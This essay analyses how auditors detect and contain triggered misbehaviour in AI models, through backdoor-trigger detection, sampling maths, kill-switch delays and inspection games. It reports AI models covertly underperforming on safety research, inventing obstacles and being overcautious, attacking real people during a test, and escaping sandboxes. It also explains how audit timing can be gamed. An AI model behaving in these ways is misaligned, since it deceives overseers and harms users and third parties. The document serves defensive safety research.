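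Khilar looked for the trigger in the weights, without running the suspect models. These were small language models that answered questions about capital cities. They ignored wrong answers suggested by the user unless a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" came first, in which case they agreed. Khilar subtracted the weights of a trusted model from those of each suspect and calculated how strongly the difference acts on each token, a fragment of text that the model reads.

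The raw ranking was almost useless because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. The rankings for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token's score in the suspect model with its scores in a few clean models and looked for unusual differences. In the example, "ledger" then ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. With the method fixed in advance, the top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, across two types of model.

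The reasoning behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of 19 per cent on the failure rate after 14 successes in 14 independent trials. But the 14 models shared only six trigger phrases, so the limit is closer to 39 per cent if the phrase determines the outcome. The task was artificial, and all the models had fewer than a billion parameters. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows how the method works can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

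Larger models may be harder to check. Khilar cites work in which classifiers that read only the weights perfectly separated poisoned models from clean ones at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, they scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. According to Khilar, the best method that runs the suspect model detected 36 of 41 planted backdoors with no false alarms.

Search can be far better at finding planted triggers than random sampling, which would usually find none of them. This advantage is much less certain for triggers that nobody planted, because researchers have few confirmed examples on which to test the methods.

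### A trigger that nobody planted

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes one possible example. OpenAI's researchers had noticed that GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles when they used it for safety research. One project on evaluating sabotage by models made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the team switched to a different model.

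IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI tested whether the subject made the difference. OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content but different names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI passages reporting that Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 per cent in the capabilities version. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

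Only part of this is misbehaviour in the sense of deliberate rule-breaking. When OpenAI excluded explicit refusals, the gap fell from 6 points to 5. It fell to 4.7 when OpenAI also excluded runs in which Astra decided, in its written reasoning, to withhold help. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only after OpenAI removed every run whose reasoning included even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research, and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits that explanation. Even so, Astra sometimes decided to do less and not to tell the user, and an honest refusal would have served the user better.

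For an audit, the motive matters less than the pattern. The subject of the task acts as a trigger, and users determine how often it occurs by choosing what to work on. The response is only partial, since Astra still does some of the safety work. It also fails at many tasks on other subjects.

### How much a targeted test saves

The number of graded items needed to tell two completion rates apart follows from a standard formula. If the auditor accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, each condition needs

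$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[0.10\times0.90+0.16\times0.84\right]}{(0.16-0.10)^2}\approx 490$$

items. A designed test therefore needs about 980 in all. If safety research makes up 1 per cent of use, and each use supplies one item, an auditor who samples at random has to go through some 49,000 uses to collect 490 safety items. For a subject that makes up one use in 10,000, the figure is 4.9 million, while the designed test still needs 980.

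These figures make both methods look better than they are, because graded items from the same task are not independent. With ten items per task and a correlation of 0.2 between them, each condition needs nearly 1,400 items instead of 490. The random sample has another weakness, because real safety tasks may be harder than real capabilities tasks, a difference that OpenAI's pairs rule out.

The random sample, however, also covers every other subject at the same time. Testing 50 suspected subjects at 980 items each takes 49,000 items, as many as the random sample, which will include about 490 items on any subject that makes up 1 per cent of use. So targeted tests save the most when the list of suspects is short or the trigger is rare. A long list also produces false alarms, two or three in 50 tests of a sound model at the 5 per cent level. A threshold strict enough to prevent them roughly doubles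 the number of items per test.

OpenAI's figures from everyday work show how many requests a well-designed test can save. When employees used Codex, its coding tool, Astra's reasoning contained a decision to withhold help without saying so in 0.25 per cent of safety requests and 0.11 per cent of capabilities requests. By the same formula, an auditor would need about 14,400 requests of each kind to detect that difference, which would mean sampling 1.44 million uses at random if 1 per cent of them concern safety. The paired tasks needed about a thirtieth as many because they measured an effect that was easier to detect.

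OpenAI didn't have to guess here, because its staff had already run into the problem. An earlier British study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, looked for something similar without such a lead. It tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. It found no confirmed sabotage, although Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to take part. Astra's gap was absent in the model before it, so a clean result for one model is poor evidence about the next, and auditors would have to run the whole list again for each release.

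Developers can also use one model to choose what another should be tested on. OpenAI has a method, LASER, that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the most valuable data for safety evaluation.

### Replaying the moment of decision

An auditor who already has a record of the misbehaviour can save still more by starting from just before it. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing the cyber skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the internet. In the worst instance, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

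Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of the 43 runs (21 per cent). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 per cent. The rate also combines how often a run reaches a point where the model might attack with how often the model attacks once it is there.

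UK AISI separated them by giving the model a standard summary of its actions so far and letting it continue in a simulated copy of the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes the variations. The rate of attacks did not fall when the researchers edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When they asked the model whether attacking would cause harm, it often said yes, but it still attacked when they let it continue. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in models from other developers.

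Anthropic ran its own replays from a particular point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of them, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

The 83 per cent is an estimate of *s*, the chance that the model acts when the trigger is present. If one run in 10,000 reached a similar point in real use, the misbehaviour would occur about once in 12,000 runs, and an auditor sampling at random would need about that many to expect a single case. Twenty replays would be enough to show that *s* is high, but the auditor would still need records of real use to estimate *r*, the chance that the trigger occurs. The 83 per cent also describes only one point in one transcript, so another situation that looks equally tempting might give a very different figure.

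A model may also doubt that a replay is real. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend against assuming that such a model would behave better with real people, and they treat the behaviour as important evidence of a failure whatever the model wrote about simulations. That seems sensible here, since the model had reasoned the same way in the original incident, when the people were real. It is harder to rule out the opposite error, where a model behaves better in the replay than it would outside because it suspects a test.

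### Searching records for the condition

Auditors can also search existing records for the trigger and read only those that contain it. Anthropic did this to check whether its models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during cyber evaluations. It first picked out transcripts in which a model might have had internet access, then looked for misconduct in those.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, staff found a set of transcripts with internet access that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. In all four, a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs such as public web addresses,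 and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

The flagged transcripts were under 2 per cent of the total. If Anthropic had chosen 9.2 million at random, it would have had about a 7 per cent chance of including at least one of the four incidents. Narrowing the search this way depended on knowing the condition and being able to recognise it with little effort. A filter can easily leave out part of what it should catch. The first search left out the fourth incident, so reading more of the transcripts it selected would not have revealed it.

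## When one event sets off every copy

A public event can reach thousands of copies of a model on the same day. The comparison between triggers and self-set rates assumed that each use meets the trigger independently and that the trigger rate stays constant. Both assumptions are reasonable if the trigger is a question about an obscure tax form, because one user asking it doesn't make another more likely to ask. They fail when many copies share the trigger, such as a date or a newly published result.

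Suppose a model is used 10,000 times a day and misbehaves whenever a use contains a certain trigger. The trigger could be a kind of request that appears in one use in 10,000, or an event that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening on any given day and appears in every use that day. Either way, a random use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing the trigger, and the model misbehaves 365 times a year on average. If the trigger is the request, the total is close to that average in almost every year. If it is the event, a year has a 96 per cent chance of passing without any misbehaviour, but the model misbehaves 10,000 times on a day when the event happens.

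The two triggers are equally bad in the long run only if harm grows in proportion to the number of misbehaviours, and often it doesn't. A bank could probably trace and reverse one wrong payment a day, but 10,000 in a day might overwhelm it. That would make the event worse than the request. But the chance of a missed failure ranks the event as much safer, because it counts one misbehaviour the same as 10,000. The event has under a 4 per cent chance of causing any misbehaviour in a year, while the request is almost certain to cause some.

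An upfront audit is also much less likely to find the event than the request. If the auditor inspects 1,000 uses in a single day, the audit has a 9.5 per cent chance of containing the request but only a 0.01 per cent chance of containing the event. Inspecting all 10,000 uses that day would not improve the chance of finding the event. The correction for clustered test prompts gives the same result. With 1,000 uses in one cluster and a correlation of 1, the design effect is 1,000, so the whole audit provides only as much information as one use. OpenAI's replay of 1.3 million conversations drew on about eight months of traffic. For an event like this one, that is about 240 daily observations, with a 2 per cent chance of including it.

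### How much a running audit lets through

After release, the auditor inspects a random fraction *a* of uses. Suppose for now that the auditor recognises any misbehaviour at once and stops every copy of the model at the first one. Each misbehaviour has a chance *a* of being in the sample, so the chance that the first *k* all escape inspection is $(1-a)^k$. Let *N* be the number of misbehaviours up to and including the first inspected one. The average of a count like this is the sum, over every *k* from 0 upwards, of the chance that the count exceeds *k*:

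$$E[N]=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-a)^k=\frac{1}{a}$$

An auditor who inspects 1 per cent of uses should therefore expect 100 misbehaviours, including the one that the auditor catches. The trigger rate affects only how long these take, which is $1/(aru)$ days on average if the model has *u* uses a day. A model that sets its own rate cannot change the average either, although at a low enough rate it may go out of service before anyone catches it. If a model misbehaves once a day and its developer retires it after 30 days, the average is 26 misbehaviours, and the auditor has a 26 per cent chance of catching one.

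On average, the model misbehaves 100 times before the auditor inspects one of those cases, but the number varies a good deal by chance. By the rule of three, there is a 5 per cent chance that it reaches about 300 or more. If the auditor recognises only half of the misbehaviours in the sample, the model misbehaves 200 times on average before the auditor catches it.

OpenAI's monitoring provides a real value for *a*. Lightweight classifiers screen much of its models' activity, and a random 5 per cent of the activity that passes goes to further review, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. If the classifiers always missed some kind of misbehaviour and the later review always recognised it, about 20 cases would occur before the review caught one.

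### What a delay adds

No auditor stops a model instantly. Let *d* be the time, in days, between the first inspected misbehaviour and the moment the last copy stops, and let *λ* be the number of misbehaviours per day. The average total is then

$$\frac{1}{a}+\lambda d$$

Suppose review and shutdown take two days. The request causes one misbehaviour a day, so the auditor finds the problem after about 100 days and 100 misbehaviours, and the two-day delay adds 2 more.

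Now suppose a common trigger makes the model misbehave in every use from then on, as would happen if it responded to any date after a certain day. The model then misbehaves 10,000 times a day, or once every 8.6 seconds. The first 100 misbehaviours take about 14 minutes, and another 20,000 occur during the two-day delay.

The table compares ways to improve the audit.

| Fraction inspected | Delay | Total with the separate trigger | Total with the common trigger |
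|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 102 | 20,100 |
| 2% | 2 days | 52 | 20,050 |
| 100% | 2 days | 3 | 20,001 |
| 1% | 1 hour | 100 | 517 |
| 1% | 35 seconds | 100 | 104 |

Against the separate trigger, more inspection helps more than a shorter delay, which makes almost no difference. Against the common trigger, inspecting every use would prevent only 99 of the 20,100 misbehaviours, while cutting the delay to an hour would prevent more than 19,500. In general, the delay allows more misbehaviours than the sampling does when the delay is longer than the average wait for the first inspected misbehaviour, $1/(a\lambda)$. That wait is 100 days for the separate trigger and 14 minutes for the common one.

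Many public events would fall in between. A developer may put the date in front of every copy through the system prompt, but a published result reaches only copies that find it on the web or whose users mention it. If 1 per cent of uses mention the result, the model misbehaves 100 times a day. The auditor should find the problem in about a day, after the first 100 misbehaviours, and the two-day delay then adds 200 more. Speed therefore matters more than sampling even when the event affects only 1 per cent of uses.

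### Noticing, deciding and halting

Developers have made some parts of the delay much shorter than others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings and has built a central system for stopping models on its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that a job halts within 35 seconds of the decision to stop or pause it.

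The software that runs the model checks with Control Room before it generates any output, and refuses if someone has stopped the job. The 35-second lag comes from temporarily stored permissions, which the software needs to handle the volume of requests, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI is trying to reduce the lag to zero. In the example, though, that would prevent only about four more misbehaviours, the number that would occur in 35 seconds.

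CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start only after someone has noticed the problem and decided to act. That can take hours, as it did in an incident in September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room. A model in training got round its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and they ended it by hand two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*.

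That incident involved a single training run, but its timings are useful in the example. At 10,000 misbehaviours a day, about 104 would occur in the 15 minutes before the alert, another 21 in the three minutes before the review, and more than 1,000 in the two and a half hours of confusion. If the alert had led straight to a 35-second halt, the total would have been about 108. Most of the misbehaviours would therefore have occurred after the alert, during the delay in deciding what to do.

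The month before, OpenAI had set a faster standard, aiming to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming up. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In the example, that hour would allow about 417 misbehaviours at worst. Pausing by default seems the right rule for a common trigger, because each minute of argument allows about seven more misbehaviours. The September run suggests that a written rule is not enough if staff expect the system to act by itself.

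Control Room covers research, but a common trigger would probably do most of its damage among the public. OpenAI says it can also withdraw public models quickly, but Diario TI notes that the company doesn't say how long this takes. Even if it took only 35 seconds, people would send about a million messages in that time, at a rate of 2.5 billion a day. A trigger present in one message in 1,000 would therefore still cause about 1,000 misbehaviours after the order to stop.

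### When one act is enough

For some harms, even the first misbehaviour is too many. A running audit then helps only if the auditor inspects that act and stops it before it takes effect. The chance of this is

$$a\times\Pr(\text{the response comes in time})$$

which can never exceed *a*. An auditor who inspects 1 per cent of uses will fail to prevent a single catastrophic act at least 99 times in 100, however quickly staff respond. An auditor who inspects everything but needs two days will always fail if the act takes effect within an hour.

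Many harmful acts take some preparation, which gives the auditor more chances to catch the model. If a model has to misbehave in ten earlier uses before it can do the real damage, and the auditor inspects 1 per cent of uses at random, the auditor has a 9.6 per cent chance of catching at least one of the ten.

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring, the monitor alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. With that warning, even the slow response in September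 would have been fast enough. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about the incident when it expanded the monitoring, and an unfamiliar one may be harder to recognise.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for one stage of training recommend an urgent alert that can automatically pause a run before harm occurs, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This is sensible for acts that build up over hours, but it does nothing about an act that is over before the alert. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "instantaneous or irremediable" as one of the criteria for the risks that the company prepares for in advance. For such risks, a developer has to rely mostly on evidence gathered before release and on limiting what any single act can do.

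A common trigger makes the single-act case worse because several copies may act at once. Suppose 100 copies encounter the trigger in the same minute and any one of them could cause the catastrophe. If the auditor has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each copy, independently of the rest, the chance of stopping all 100 is about 37 per cent.

### The 2019 warning

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano warned that many AI systems might fail together. He argued that training can produce patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, and that these could come to dominate a system and cause sudden breakdowns. Hubinger and colleagues took up the scenario later that year. They argued that while people still understand and run most things themselves, they can probably recover even from a catastrophic failure, such as one in a system that controls large-scale infrastructure. As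 people come to depend on automated systems to keep track of a more complicated world, they eventually lose the ability to recover from a correlated failure of many systems at once.

Christiano thought this might be most likely to happen first during a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a war between states or a natural disaster. The same event could then raise both *λ* and *d* in the formula $1/a+\lambda d$. A team that normally stops a model within an hour might need two days during a flood. In the example, the longer delay alone would raise the number of misbehaviours before the model is stopped from about 417 to 20,000. An auditor who multiplies the usual rate of misbehaviour by the usual delay will miss the increase in both.

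Hubinger and colleagues described the failure as a cascade, which could also mean that the first few failures change the world in a way that sets off the rest. Stopping the first copies quickly might prevent this. It would help much less if the trigger were a date, because every copy encounters the date regardless of what the others do. The warning is an argument about a possible future, with no estimate of how likely such a failure is.

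### Common-cause failure in engineering

Engineers have a tested way to quantify the risk of failures that happen together. A nuclear plant may have several emergency pumps so that the plant stays safe if one fails, but a flood or a maintenance mistake can disable all of them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it often contributes significantly to the estimated risk of reactor core damage.

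The simplest model for it is the beta-factor model. It splits each component's chance of failure, *q*, into a share *β* that comes from common causes and a share 1 − *β* that comes from causes particular to that component. When a common cause occurs, every component in the group fails, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains. For *N* components, the chance that all fail together is roughly

$$\beta q+\left[(1-\beta)q\right]^N$$

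Suppose ten copies of a model each handle one task at the same moment, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misbehaving. If the copies were independent, the chance that all ten misbehave would be $10^{-40}$. If only 1 per cent of misbehaviour (the share *β*) comes from causes common to every copy, the chance is about one in a million. Almost all of that chance comes from the common causes, so adding more copies barely changes it.

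Engineers reduce *β* by finding what components have in common, such as their design, maintenance or surroundings, and varying it. Copies of one AI model have identical weights, so they have about as much in common as any components could. Their system prompts and users differ, which may help against some triggers. Using models from several developers should help more, although the replays of the Mythos 5 incident suggest that those models would not be fully independent.

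*β* is much harder to estimate for an AI model than for a pump. The nuclear industry can pool failure records from many plants over decades, and IEC 61508 has a scoring method for electronic systems, though critics find it too general. Suppose an auditor has a year's record of 365 unrelated misbehaviours by one AI model. The obvious estimate of *β* is 0, and the rule of three seems to put it below 1 per cent. If a common trigger then makes the model misbehave in all 10,000 of its uses in a day, the estimate rises to 96 per cent. The rule of three fails here because it assumes that the misbehaviours are independent, and the auditor needed to find out whether they were.

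Shock models are probably a better fit than the beta-factor model. They treat the common cause as an outside shock with its own frequency, and some versions also give each component a chance of failing when the shock arrives. For an AI model, the frequency is the yearly rate *h*, and the chance of failing is *s*, the share of triggers it acts on. An auditor can estimate *s* by testing, even if *h* is little better than a guess. The beta-factor model combines *h* and *s* into a single number, which the auditor can't measure until after a disaster.

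Common causes can also affect the safeguards. Developers often rely on defence in depth, using several layers of protection so that one can fail without causing harm. Dung and Mai (2025) argue that its success depends on how far the layers' failures are correlated. If two layers each fail 1 time in 100 and their failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. If a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause, both fail together about 11 times as often.

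When one AI model monitors another, the same event may affect both, since they may have similar training. Suppose the monitor normally recognises 90 per cent of the misbehaviour it inspects. An auditor who has it inspect 1 per cent of uses should expect about 111 misbehaviours up to and including the first one recognised. If the event cuts the monitor's recognition rate to 9 per cent, that figure rises to about 1,111.

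Developers can at least decide in advance what happens when a shared safeguard breaks. If Control Room stops working, the software that runs OpenAI's frontier research models rejects every request until Control Room is restored. The failure would still affect every job at once, but OpenAI would lose research time instead of leaving its models running with no central way to stop them.

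## Inspection schedules and who chooses the moment

An auditor who cannot watch a model all the time has to decide when to look. The best schedule depends on whether the model chooses when to misbehave or outside events set the timing.

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and another party that may gain by breaking a rule. Game theorists first applied these models to arms control in the 1960s, and later to accounting and environmental surveillance (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*). The other party in these games chooses when to break the rule, whereas in the worst case for an upfront audit, the AI model chose how often to misbehave.

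### Dresher's game

Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation published the classic inspection game in 1962. An inspector has a few inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. A violator may break the rule in at most one period and can count the inspector's visits. If the inspector is there when the violation happens, the inspector catches the violator and the game ends.

The smallest case has two periods and one inspection. The violator gains 1 if the inspector misses the violation, loses 1 if the inspector catches it, and gets 0 for never violating. Let *x* be the chance that the inspector comes in the first period. Violating in the first period has an average payoff of $(1-x)-x$, or $1-2x$.

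A violator who waits can see whether the inspector has come. If so, no inspection is left, and a violation in the second period is worth 1. If not, the inspector is sure to come in the second period, and the violator does nothing. Waiting is therefore worth *x*. The inspector wants the better of these two options to be worth as little as possible, which happens when they are equal:

$$1-2x=x,\qquad x=\tfrac13$$

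The inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 1/3, which gives the violator an expected payoff of 1/3. The violator should also randomise, violating in the first period with probability 1/3. Under these strategies, the violator succeeds four times in nine, is caught once in nine and never tries in the other four. The inspector therefore misses 80 per cent of the violations that occur.

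Now suppose the violation is equally likely to fall in either period by chance. The inspector catches it half the time under any schedule, even one published in advance, and its average value is 0. If 70 per cent of violations fell in the second period, the inspector should always inspect then, which would lower the value to −0.4. But a violator who could choose the period would always act in the first and always succeed against that schedule.

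The violator has an advantage in the small game because it can see whether the inspection has already happened. If it had to pick a period without knowing this, the inspector could choose a period by tossing a fair coin, and the value of the game would fall from 1/3 to 0.

For *T* periods and *k* inspections, the value to a violator who chooses is

$$\binom{T-1}{k}\Big/\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{T}{i}$$

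With ten periods and one inspection, this value is 0.82 for a violator who chooses when to act and 0.80 for a violation that falls by chance. With five inspections, the values are 0.20 and 0, and with nine they are 0.001 and −0.8. The gap widens because a violator who chooses can decline to act when the odds are bad, while a party whose misbehaviour follows an outside event cannot.

### More than one violation

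In Dresher's model, the violator stops after one success. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) allows several violations with different rewards. Its example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, in which the theft that completes a bomb is the most valuable.

Von Stengel proved that the best inspection schedule does not depend on how many thefts have already succeeded, which an inspector would not normally know. The best probability of inspecting in any period depends only on the size of the penalty and on how many periods and inspections remain. This holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. If getting caught ends the game and brings no further penalty, the best schedule is a simple random sample, in which every set of periods is equally likely. With a penalty, the best schedule favours later periods, as in the small game.

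An auditor can therefore use the right schedule against a party that chooses when to misbehave, even without knowing what the model has already done. If misbehaviour is equally likely in every period, the same schedule works as well as a fixed one, but no better.

### Misbehaviour that lasts

In Dresher's game, the inspector has to be present at the moment of the violation to catch it. Much misbehaviour lasts longer, and an inspector will find it at the next visit. The important quantity is then the delay between the start of the misbehaviour and that visit.

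Suppose an auditor inspects every 30 days. If an outside event starts the misbehaviour on a random day, the average delay before the next inspection is 15 days. A party that can choose the day will start just after an inspection, which makes the delay the full 30 days. For inspections spaced evenly *G* days apart, the delay is *G*/2 on average when the start is random and *G* when it is chosen.

Uneven gaps make the average delay longer for a start set by chance, because a random day is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. If gaps of 10 and 50 days alternate, the mean gap is still 30 days, but five starts in six fall in a long gap, and the average delay rises to almost 22 days. If *X* is the length of a gap, the average delay is

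$$\frac{E[X^2]}{2\,E[X]}$$

For even gaps, the average delay is *G*/2. If the auditor inspects at random with the same small chance at every moment, $E[X^2]$ is $2G^2$ and the average delay is *G*. A party that chooses the moment also waits *G* on average, since no moment is better than any other.

Random inspections remove the advantage of choosing when to misbehave, but only by doubling the delay for misbehaviour with an outside trigger. A party that can see the inspections can start just after one and have 30 days on average before the next, whether the timing is fixed or random. Random timing protects the auditor only if the inspections are hidden, or if the party can stop misbehaving before the next visit or be deterred.

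### Hidden inspections

The benefit of hiding an inspection's timing is easiest to measure when there is only one inspection to hide. Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, considered a plant that has a thorough check at the end of every year and one extra inspection during the year. The operator may start diverting material at any time and wants the diversion to go unnoticed for as long as possible.

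*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) found that if the operator can see the extra inspection, the best date is a fixed one at mid-year. Diversion then lasts half a year. If the operator can't see the inspection, a random date is better. The chance that the inspector has come by time *t*, measured in years, should be $-\ln(1-t)$, which reaches 1 after about 63 per cent of the year. Diversion then lasts 1/*e*, or 0.37, years on average.

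If an outside event starts the diversion on a random day, the average delay is 0.25 years with the fixed mid-year inspection and 0.30 years with the random date. Randomising the inspection date therefore shortens the delay by about seven weeks when an operator chooses when to start, but lengthens it by less than three weeks when the diversion starts at random.

The inspector can get most of this benefit without complete freedom to choose dates. By Krieger's figures, the operator's average delay is 0.46 years when the inspector has three possible dates, 0.41 with seven and 0.37 with a hundred. *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (Diamond, 1982) solves the same kind of problem for any number of hidden inspections.

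Krieger points out that engineers use much the same mathematics for machines that may break down unnoticed. Although nobody chooses when a machine fails, an engineer who assumes the worst about the timing gets the same random schedule. That assumption is too pessimistic for a trigger if the auditor has reason to think the trigger is equally likely to occur on any day.

Over a long period without a known year-end check, an auditor whose inspections are hidden can avoid the trade-off by inspecting every 30 days from a secret, randomly chosen first date. If a party can't see any of the inspections, its misbehaviour goes an average of 15 days before the next one, whenever it starts, the same as when an outside event triggers it. An auditor who reads stored records may be able to keep inspections hidden. But anyone who learns the date of one inspection can work out all the later ones.

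Random timing also does not help against a party that knows which dates were drawn. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that reports a figure in each of 12 rounds, four of which an auditor checks at random. When the firm knew which four, it reported honestly in those and exaggerated in the other eight, so the auditor saw no discrepancy. When the auditor kept the draw private, the discrepancy reappeared. A firm that chose eight rounds blindly would avoid all four checks only 1 time in 495. The simulation used invented data, but those odds are the same for any firm. If an outside event triggers the misbehaviour, publishing the dates would not make the audit less effective.

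### Predictable or random?

Economists have also asked which inspection schedule gives people the strongest reason to behave well. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that nursing homes in the United States reduce their efforts after an inspection and increase them as the next one approaches, and that patient survival follows the same pattern. They estimate that unpredictable timing produces as much extra effort as inspecting 10 per cent more often, with little loss of information.

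In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) distinguish between inspecting a firm to learn its quality and inspecting it to give it a reason to keep quality high. If learning matters most, regular reviews are best, because an inspection soon after the last one reveals little. If incentives matter most, the regulator should inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment. When both matter, the best schedule can combine the two approaches. The regulator leaves firms alone for a period after an inspection, then inspects some immediately and the rest at random.

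Suppose a firm's incentive to prepare for an inspection halves for every 30 days the inspection is away, and the firm keeps up its efforts only if the incentive never falls below half its full strength. A regular schedule then needs an inspection every 30 days, because the incentive is weakest just after one. With random inspections, the average incentive stays constant, and one inspection every 43 days on average is enough, which is 31 per cent fewer.

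The saving from the random schedule would come with a longer delay if an outside event set off the misbehaviour. The average delay before the next inspection would be 43 days, compared with 15 days for regular inspections every 30 days.

In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle (2023) found that whether inspections should be predictable also depends on the task. In their model, an agent works or shirks on a project that ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown. If an inspection reveals past shirking, the employer ends the project. The cheapest way to keep the agent working is to inspect at regular intervals if work mainly speeds up breakthroughs, and at random if it mainly prevents breakdowns.

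The reason is that the best timing depends on how long a shirking agent expects the project to last. Random inspections sometimes come early and sometimes late. An agent whose shirking may soon cause a breakdown worries much more about the early ones, so random timing deters it effectively. An agent whose shirking only delays a breakthrough expects to stay longer, and a certain inspection on a known date deters it more efficiently.

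If shirking does not always leave evidence, a second inspection soon after the first will probably find nothing new. In that case, the best schedule for tasks that are mainly about preventing breakdowns starts with a period without inspections, followed by inspections at random times. If inspections are very imprecise, regular intervals are best for both kinds of task.

### What carries over to an outside trigger

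Ball and Knoepfle's result on preventing breakdowns doesn't justify random audits if an outside event sets off the misbehaviour, even though preventing breakdowns sounds like the closer match to AI safety. Their result assumes an agent who weighs the benefits of shirking against the risk of losing the project. Varas and colleagues assume a firm that cares about its reputation. Both papers also assume that the inspector can commit to a schedule, which matters only if the other party responds to it.

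The parts about information still apply. In the model of Varas and colleagues, a firm's quality changes partly by chance, even when the firm does its best. Similarly, an AI model that was sound at the last inspection may since have encountered the trigger for its misbehaviour. The longer the auditor waits, the less the last result reveals about the AI model's present behaviour, which favours regular reviews. The argument for spacing out imperfect inspections also applies, because it depends on how evidence builds up and not on anyone's motives.

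Varas and colleagues assume that every inspection reveals a firm's true quality. That assumption is too generous in both cases, because an auditor who inspects an AI model on an ordinary day learns nothing about how it will respond to a trigger that has not yet appeared.

### Deterrence

Inspections can prevent misbehaviour without finding any, as long as the inspected party fears the consequences. Suppose a violator gains 1 if the inspector misses the violation and loses 9 if the inspector catches it. Under Avenhaus's condition, anyone who weighs these outcomes will obey the rule once the chance of detection exceeds 10 per cent.

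A model that misbehaves whenever its trigger appears will do so however often the auditor inspects it. Inspections therefore help only by finding the problem, because the threat of being caught doesn't deter the model.

A smaller penalty is enough to deter an operator who can't see inspections happen. For the plant with one extra inspection a year, Avenhaus's formulas imply that, if inspections make no errors, an operator who can see the inspection will obey when the penalty for detection is more than half of the gain from a full year of undetected diversion. If the operator can't see the inspection, 37 per cent is enough. Both figures apply only to a party that weighs the penalty against the gain.

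Heavier penalties may make triggered misbehaviour harder to find. Avenhaus uses the Munich transport system to show that a passenger is indifferent between paying the fare and dodging it when the chance of a ticket check equals the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €4 and a fine of €60, inspectors need to check 1 passenger in 15. If the fine doubles, 1 in 30 is enough. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies this "paradox of penalties" to the oversight of AI models. In its model, a larger penalty leads the auditor to inspect less, and the chance that the AI behaves well depends only on the auditor's costs and benefits.

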